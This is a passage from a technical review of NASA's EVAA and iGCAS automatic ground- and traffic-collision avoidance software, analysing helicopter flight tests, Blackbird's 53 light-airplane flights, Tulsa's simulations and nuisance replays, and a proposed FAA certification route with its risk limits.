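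The team tested iGCAS alone, in two runs. In the first, the S-76 descended toward Long Island Sound at about 1,100 feet per minute. The test rules required a 1,500-foot buffer above the water, so if iGCAS had done nothing when the helicopter reached the buffer, the pilots would still have had about 80 seconds before hitting the water. In the second, iGCAS had to avoid a virtual wall 3,000 feet tall.

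By then, iGCAS could evaluate descending and level turns as well as the three escape maneuvers in its patent, and its map had a point about every 10 feet. Baccheschi and colleagues present the runs as a demonstration but do not say which maneuver iGCAS selected or how close the helicopter came to the buffer. Two runs are far too few to estimate a protection rate.

### The pilots and the software that guarded EVAA

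Each helicopter had a NASA research pilot in the right seat and a Sikorsky safety pilot in the left. Either could quickly disconnect the automation. The crews would normally stop the test unless at least one pilot could see the other helicopter by the time the two aircraft were 0.75 nautical miles apart.

How much the pilots did in an escape depended on the program:

| Program | Who decided on the escape | Who flew it |
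|---|---|---|
| ACAS-Xr, urgent commands | ACAS-Xr | The middleware or the research pilot, depending on the test |
| ACAS-Xr, earlier guidance | The research pilot | The research pilot |
| Autonomous Operations Planner | The research pilot, from a list of routes | The middleware |

In the slowest ACAS-Xr encounters, the pilots flew the whole test by hand and the middleware did not control the helicopters. Probably eight of the 33 encounters were flown this way, because the middleware could not collect the pilot's ratings for eight of them.

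Sikorsky's flight software, MATRIX, provided another layer of protection. Its developers designed it to level A, while NASA developed the middleware and the research programs to the much less demanding level D. If NASA's software pushed the helicopter to one of MATRIX's limits, the aircraft would revert to Sikorsky's flight controls.

This was itself a form of run-time assurance, but EVAA was the untrusted controller. The arrangement let NASA change EVAA's software quickly without proving that every version was safe. It also means the flights provide little evidence that EVAA could serve as the trusted system guarding somebody else's software.

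One automatic approach showed why the extra protection was useful. The middleware was supposed to level the Black Hawk off at 30 feet, but an altitude error made the helicopter seem higher than it was, and it did not level off as expected. The crew corrected the problem during the approach, and the team then raised the target to 100 feet. iGCAS was part of the same software but was not active, and it might have relied on the same wrong altitude if it had been.

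## Tests in light airplanes, 2022 to 2025

Automatic ground-collision avoidance may benefit private aircraft more than it did fighters. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the technology could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents in American private aircraft and save about 110 lives a year.

The FAA sponsored two evaluations of EVAA's terrain monitor. Blackbird Aerospace of Rosamond, California, flew the monitor in a real airplane, and the University of Tulsa tested it in simulations and on recordings of ordinary flights. Both studies covered only the terrain monitor, so the Moral Compass had no conflicts between monitors to resolve. They do help to show how often the monitor saves the airplane and how often it interferes without cause, which NASA's own accounts leave unanswered.

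### Blackbird's 53 flights

Blackbird's team included test pilots and engineers who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes a research aircraft with a commercially available electronic flight display, autopilot and autothrottle. A separate computer ran a version of the software labeled EVAA/MW 1.4, and a coupler passed its commands to the autopilot.

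The team made 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. The pilots recreated accidents from federal investigation files in which a pilot had flown a working aircraft into the ground, and the system avoided the terrain. LeClair and colleagues don't say how many accidents they recreated.

A certified autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g, against 5 g in the F-16, so the team had reason to fear that its recoveries would have to start annoyingly early. The early flight data suggested that they would not, because a choice of several escape paths made up for much of the weaker pull, consistent with the earlier ridge calculation.

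The flights also gave an early indication of how late a rescue should come in a private airplane. The F-16 system waits until 1.5 seconds remain. LeClair and colleagues consider 4 to 10 seconds acceptable for a civilian pilot who is disoriented or unaware of the danger, though they call their observations limited.

They describe the system as low-nuisance in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground, and near airports, but give no nuisance rate. The test pilots judged some activations to be nuisances. Even 61.3 hours without a nuisance would show with 95% confidence only that nuisances occur less than about once in 20 hours. Blackbird's proposed goal for cruising flight over mountains is one in 1,000 hours, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance.

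The team also found "critical deficiencies" in the EVAA software. LeClair and colleagues do not describe them, but refer readers to a separate technical report for details. The software's avoidance of terrain in recreated accidents therefore does not show that this version was ready for private owners.

### Nuisances that pass the existing standard

Blackbird compared its results with the industry standard for terrain warning systems. Every activation met the standard's limits on unnecessary alerts, including those the team had confirmed as nuisances and some caused by system errors.

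To see why, LeClair and colleagues converted the standard's limits into time available, the seconds left before a 2 g pull-up would no longer clear the ground. These are their results for cruising flight:

| Descent rate | Time left at the earliest permitted warning | Time left at the latest permitted warning |
|---|---|---|
| 250 feet per minute | 137 s | 51 s |
| 500 feet per minute | 77 s | 27 s |
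| 2,000 feet per minute | 32 s | 9 s |
| 4,000 feet per minute | 24 s | 6 s |

In a shallow descent, even the latest permitted warning comes almost a minute before the pilot has to pull up. Pilots may tolerate a message that early, but an autopilot that took the controls then would be a nuisance to any pilot.

LeClair and colleagues propose keeping the standard's heights but not its timing. In cruise, a recovery would have to clear the ground by 200 feet, and pilots would have to be able to fly at 500 feet without interference. Near a runway, those heights would be 100 and 250 feet.

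### Tulsa's simulated Cessna

The Tulsa team tested a different version, EVAA 3.3 R1, on a simulated 1982 Cessna 172P. The evaluation was not fully independent, since Hook co-invented iGCAS and NASA's Skoog and Williams advised on tuning, but the team did criticize the software.

The simulation had no human pilot, so the team wrote an autopilot to fly the recoveries. It limits the angle at which the wings meet the air to prevent a stall. It is also designed to limit the pull-up to 3.42 g, 10% below the Cessna's structural limit. Below 75 knots, the airplane's best climbing speed, it holds the airplane level until the speed builds up. An ordinary speed controller would lower the nose to gain speed, which is the wrong response just above a hillside.

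In 20-degree dives at 50 to 90 knots, the simulated airplane lost at most about 80 feet of altitude. At 150 knots, it exceeded the structural limit by about 0.2 g, so the autopilot needed more work.

This autopilot can pull up much harder than the ones LeClair and colleagues describe. By the earlier formula, a 2 g pull-up loses nearly two and a half times as much height as one at 3.42 g. Tulsa's protection results therefore apply to EVAA combined with this particular autopilot, and an autopilot with gentler pull-ups might do worse unless EVAA started its recoveries earlier.

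### Where the predicted path was wrong

The Tulsa team ran 645 trials to find out whether the simulated airplane stayed inside the widening strip of terrain that EVAA checks along its predicted path, using the measure

excess deviation = distance from the predicted path − allowed error.

A positive result means that the airplane strayed over ground that EVAA had not checked for that maneuver.

In the standard test, the airplane weighed 1,754 pounds and flew at 90 knots in a gentle descent. The team then changed one condition at a time:

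- **Speed:** The straight climb stayed within its limits at all 14 speeds. The left turn exceeded them at ten speeds and the right turn at five, by up to 200 feet.
- **Bank:** Predictions were good when the airplane started with up to 35 degrees of bank. From a 60-degree left bank, the straight climb and right turn ended up to 600 feet outside their limits.
- **Wind:** Turns went outside their limits in winds above 10 knots.
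- **Weight:** Half of the left turns exceeded their limits in tests of eight normal loadings. Heavier loads made the predictions worse.

Not all of the errors were dangerous. The airplane generally climbed better than predicted, so EVAA tended to act early. Sideways errors are more concerning, because a turn tighter or wider than expected could take the airplane toward a different hill.

### 64,493 attempts to hit the ground

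For the main protection test, the team generated 64,493 random scenarios over about 2,500 square miles of southern California, with mostly flat land in the north and mountains in the south. Each scenario started with the airplane flying at 55 to 120 knots, banked up to 60 degrees, and at a vertical speed between a 500-foot-per-minute climb and a 1,000-foot-per-minute descent. The team rejected starting points where EVAA would already have been active, since on a real flight it would have acted before the airplane reached them.

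One autopilot then flew the airplane toward the ground. EVAA checked the situation once a second, and when it called for an escape, the recovery autopilot took over. Afterward, the team compared the flight path with a detailed map from the US Geological Survey and counted any path that touched the terrain as a crash.

EVAA activated in 49,804 scenarios, and the airplane crashed in 771 of those, which gives a protection rate of 98.45%. The team discarded one crash that occurred without an activation, because the airplane had started very close to the terrain. In the remaining scenarios, EVAA did not activate and the airplane did not crash.

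The published rates for each maneuver imply these crash counts:

| Escape maneuver | Activations | Crashes | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left climbing turn | 7,337 | 248 | 96.61% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 14 | 97.65% |
| Right climbing turn | 41,869 | 509 | 98.78% |

Left turns failed nearly three times as often as right turns. Hook and colleagues attribute this to the tuning of the predictions, an explanation that fits the results of the trajectory tests. The straight climb had too few crashes for a reliable comparison.

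EVAA chose the right turn in 84% of activations, although random positions and headings should have made left and right turns about equally useful. Hook and colleagues do not explain the imbalance. Over flat ground, the two turns are nearly mirror images, so a small bias in the predictions or a tie-breaking rule could determine the choice almost every time.

Crashes were concentrated in the mountains, and many happened near stall speed. A slow airplane has little speed to trade for height, and its engine produces less power at high altitude. Yet ground clearance tended to be greater where the terrain rose more steeply during the recovery. Hook and colleagues suggest that EVAA underestimates the airplane's climb and so activates earlier over rising ground. That could give most airplanes extra clearance in the mountains while still leaving a few slow ones unable to outclimb the slope.

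Errors in the terrain map seemed to matter less. NASA's compressed map was typically about 15 feet too high because the compression method places each tile above the ground it represents. The largest error was 150 feet, and the airplane recovered in that trial.

### What the 98.45% measures

With nearly 50,000 activations, chance alone would change the protection rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The choice of scenarios matters much more. If EVAA failed in 0.5% of activations over flat ground and 2.6% of those in mountains, an equal mix would give a failure rate of 1.55%, as in the Tulsa test, but testing the same software only in mountains would give 2.6%.

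Several choices probably made the test easier than real flying. Every airplane weighed 1,754 pounds, although the heaviest normal loading in the trajectory tests was 2,264 pounds and EVAA predicted the trajectories of heavy airplanes less accurately. The scenarios varied the horizontal wind, but the published list of conditions does not include air sinking behind ridges. A recovery counted as a success if it cleared the ground by one foot, while the minimum in Blackbird's proposal is 100 feet.

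The starting conditions also made the test harder. They included flying at 55 knots in a 60-degree bank just above a mountain, which few private pilots do.

The percentage also isn't the share of crashes that EVAA prevented. To calculate that, the team would have had to run each scenario again with EVAA turned off, because some of the airplanes might have missed the ground anyway. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how often pilots get into such situations, how many aircraft have the system, and how many pilots leave it on. A system with 98.45% protection that half of pilots switched off would prevent only about 49% of the crashes it was designed for, while one with 90% protection that every pilot left on would prevent 90%.

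### Replaying ordinary flights

To measure how often EVAA would interfere, the Tulsa team fed it position reports that Cessna 172s had broadcast near Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021. The team recorded each time EVAA would have taken control. None of these flights ended in a collision.

The recordings contained 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours of flying. EVAA would have activated 6,757 times, about twice an hour, and at least once in 34.05% of segments. A gap of more than 30 seconds in the data started a new segment, so one flight could count as several. The share of complete flights with an activation may well be higher as a result.

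About 4% of segments had five or more activations, and together they account for over 40% of all activations. Most came from pilots practicing landings, who triggered EVAA at the same point on each circuit.

To prevent this, EVAA already stored a rectangle around each known runway and suppressed activations inside it. In the March data, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Most of the rest were also near runways, just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of a runway instead. That would further reduce nuisance activations, but it would also remove protection from a pilot about to hit a hill on the way to the airport.

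One pilot triggered the ground-collision system while practicing emergency landings away from any recorded runway, and the team judged several of those activations to be warranted. Such a system cannot easily distinguish a deliberate landing in a field from an accidental one.

### Why one study found few nuisances and the other many

The two teams tested different software, and neither explains how version 1.4 relates to version 3.3 R1. Blackbird's pilots flew a limited test program, while the Tulsa recordings include months of student pilots circling a busy airport. A system that performs well in cruise could still be intolerable in that kind of training.

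The Tulsa team also had to reconstruct much of the data EVAA needs. Position reports arrive at most once a second and don't include the bank angle. The team filled in the gaps between reports, ignored the wind when calculating airspeed, and estimated the bank angle from the rate of turn. Errors in satellite-based positions sometimes made an airplane on the runway appear to be beside it. In a few cases, a false altitude near zero triggered EVAA.

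A more serious problem is that the bank angle equations published by Hook and colleagues leave out gravity, so they give a bank of 45 degrees for any level turn, however gentle. A Cessna flying at 90 knots and turning at 3 degrees per second banks at about 14 degrees, according to the turn formula given earlier. The error may be only in the write-up, but if the team's software used the same equations, EVAA would have allowed too much time to roll out of gentle turns, which could have caused unnecessary activations.

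The replay could also count one problem several times. On a real flight, EVAA would have flown the airplane away from the ground after the first activation. In a recording, the airplane continues along its original path and may trigger EVAA again.

Because of these differences, Tulsa's two activations an hour is a poor estimate of what a pilot would experience. It is still a strong warning about flying near airports, because the activations recurred in the same kinds of maneuver and the protection tests independently showed EVAA acting early. Blackbird's flights had better data, but they can't rule the problem out because they covered too few hours and have no published activation count. Replaying Blackbird's recordings through both versions, once with the full flight data and once with only the position reports, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the software and how much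 from the reconstruction.

In a full EVAA system, a false request from the terrain monitor near a busy airport could compete with a real one from the traffic monitor.

### Blackbird's route to certification

In 2017, the FAA changed its rules for small airplanes, known as Part 23, to specify safety outcomes instead of particular designs. LeClair and colleagues use this flexibility to propose a certification route for ground-collision systems in single-engine piston airplanes of up to 6,000 pounds. They take most of the requirements from existing guidance on autopilots, terrain warnings and traffic avoidance.

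The main design assumption is that the ground-collision system is functionally independent of the autopilot. The system would send the autopilot a requested path, much as a navigation system does, and the autopilot would follow that path within its normal limits. A faulty request could therefore make the airplane turn or climb when it shouldn't, but could not drive the control surfaces to their mechanical limits. The pilot would get a clear alert and could disconnect the system.

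A ground-collision avoidance system often has to work at altitudes below the operating limits of current autopilots. For example, pilots of a Piper Cherokee with Garmin's GFC 500 must disengage it below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on an approach. Manufacturers would need to show that an emergency exception to these limits was safe.

LeClair and colleagues conclude that the software should meet level C, two steps below the strictest level. The 2016 proposal for light-airplane autopilots called for level A in the parts that guard against a potentially fatal autopilot failure. Blackbird instead bases the level on the harm the ground-collision system itself could cause. A false activation is usually easy to correct in clear daylight, but in cloud or at night near the ground, it could be fatal if the pilot reacted too slowly or did not recognize it as false.

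### How much risk a safety system may add

LeClair and colleagues judge the overall benefit by a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (N + U + I)/W.

W is the number of collisions that would happen without the system. With the system, N is the number it was never designed to prevent, U is the number it tries to prevent but doesn't, and I is the number it causes. A ratio below one means fewer collisions overall.

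Suppose 100 airplanes would hit the ground without the system. The system isn't designed to prevent 20 of those crashes, fails to prevent two of the other 80, and causes three new ones. The ratio is 25/100, or 0.25. Most people would accept that tradeoff, but the three new crashes would happen to pilots who had been flying safely. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX that preventing accidents is not enough if nobody has fully considered the ones the safety system might cause.

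LeClair and colleagues would therefore limit false activations that create a risk of collision to one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 in cruise. Normal guidance for these airplanes limits hazardous failures to one per 100,000 hours, so the proposal is ten times as lenient near airports. They justify this with the FAA's guidance for traffic avoidance systems, which allows the same rates.

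Whether the limits are strict enough depends on how many false activations pilots can correct. The FAA's baseline for private flying was 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, so a ground-collision system that prevented 26.2% of them would prevent about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. A system that only just met the cruise limit would cancel this benefit if about one in four of its dangerous false activations ended in a fatal crash. At the airport limit, one in 40 would cancel it. This comparison is rough because it uses an average accident rate for all phases of flight.

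The limit for failed rescues is less clear. LeClair and colleagues set it at one in 1,000, but they express it per flight hour in some places and per activation in their main argument. If pilots needed rescuing once in 10,000 hours, a system that failed every time would still meet the hourly limit. Tulsa's failure rate of 1.55% is about 15 times the per-activation limit.

The stricter reading better fits their argument that the system should take over only when it is more likely than an average pilot to avoid the ground. If it activated at a point where one pilot in 1,000 would crash, and then failed 1.55% of the time, it would increase the danger. Activating later would make the system compare better with the pilots, because more of those still heading for the ground would be unable to save themselves, but it would also leave less room for the recovery.

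LeClair and colleagues say that flight tests alone cannot establish such small probabilities and that developers will need large numbers of simulations. Tulsa's simulations measured failed rescues but not the crashes a false activation might cause, because the replayed airplanes never flew the escape maneuvers. Measuring those crashes would require simulations that start with safe flights, introduce errors in the map or sensors, and let EVAA fly the airplane after each false activation.
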